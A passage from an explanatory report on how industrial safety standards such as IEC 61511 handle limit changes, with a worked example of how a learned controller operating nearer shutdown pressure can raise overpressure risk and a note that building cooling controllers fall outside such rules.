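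Of the three sets of rules, this standard has the strictest requirements for changing a limit. Before anyone alters a shutdown point in the safety system, competent people have to analyse the effect on safety, and someone with authority has to approve the change. The plant must then document and test it.

The learned controller normally belongs to the ordinary control system, so its retraining and economic limits don't go through this procedure, but they can still affect safety. Suppose that under the old controller a vessel reached its shutdown pressure once every ten years, and that the shutdown fails one time in 500. The pressure would rise past the shutdown point unchecked about once in 5,000 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit and reaches the shutdown pressure once a year, that would happen about once in 500 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. IEC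 61511 requires plants to compare how often a safety function has to act with the rate assumed in the hazard analysis. That comparison should reveal the change, but possibly only after several shutdowns.

The standard also doesn't cover ordinary building cooling. Article 14 would probably not apply to a controller that only saved energy there, and the CISA guidance would not be binding. If a university raised its cooling plant's upper temperature limit from 45 to 47°F, nobody would have to write down why 47°F was safe unless a local rule or a contract required it.
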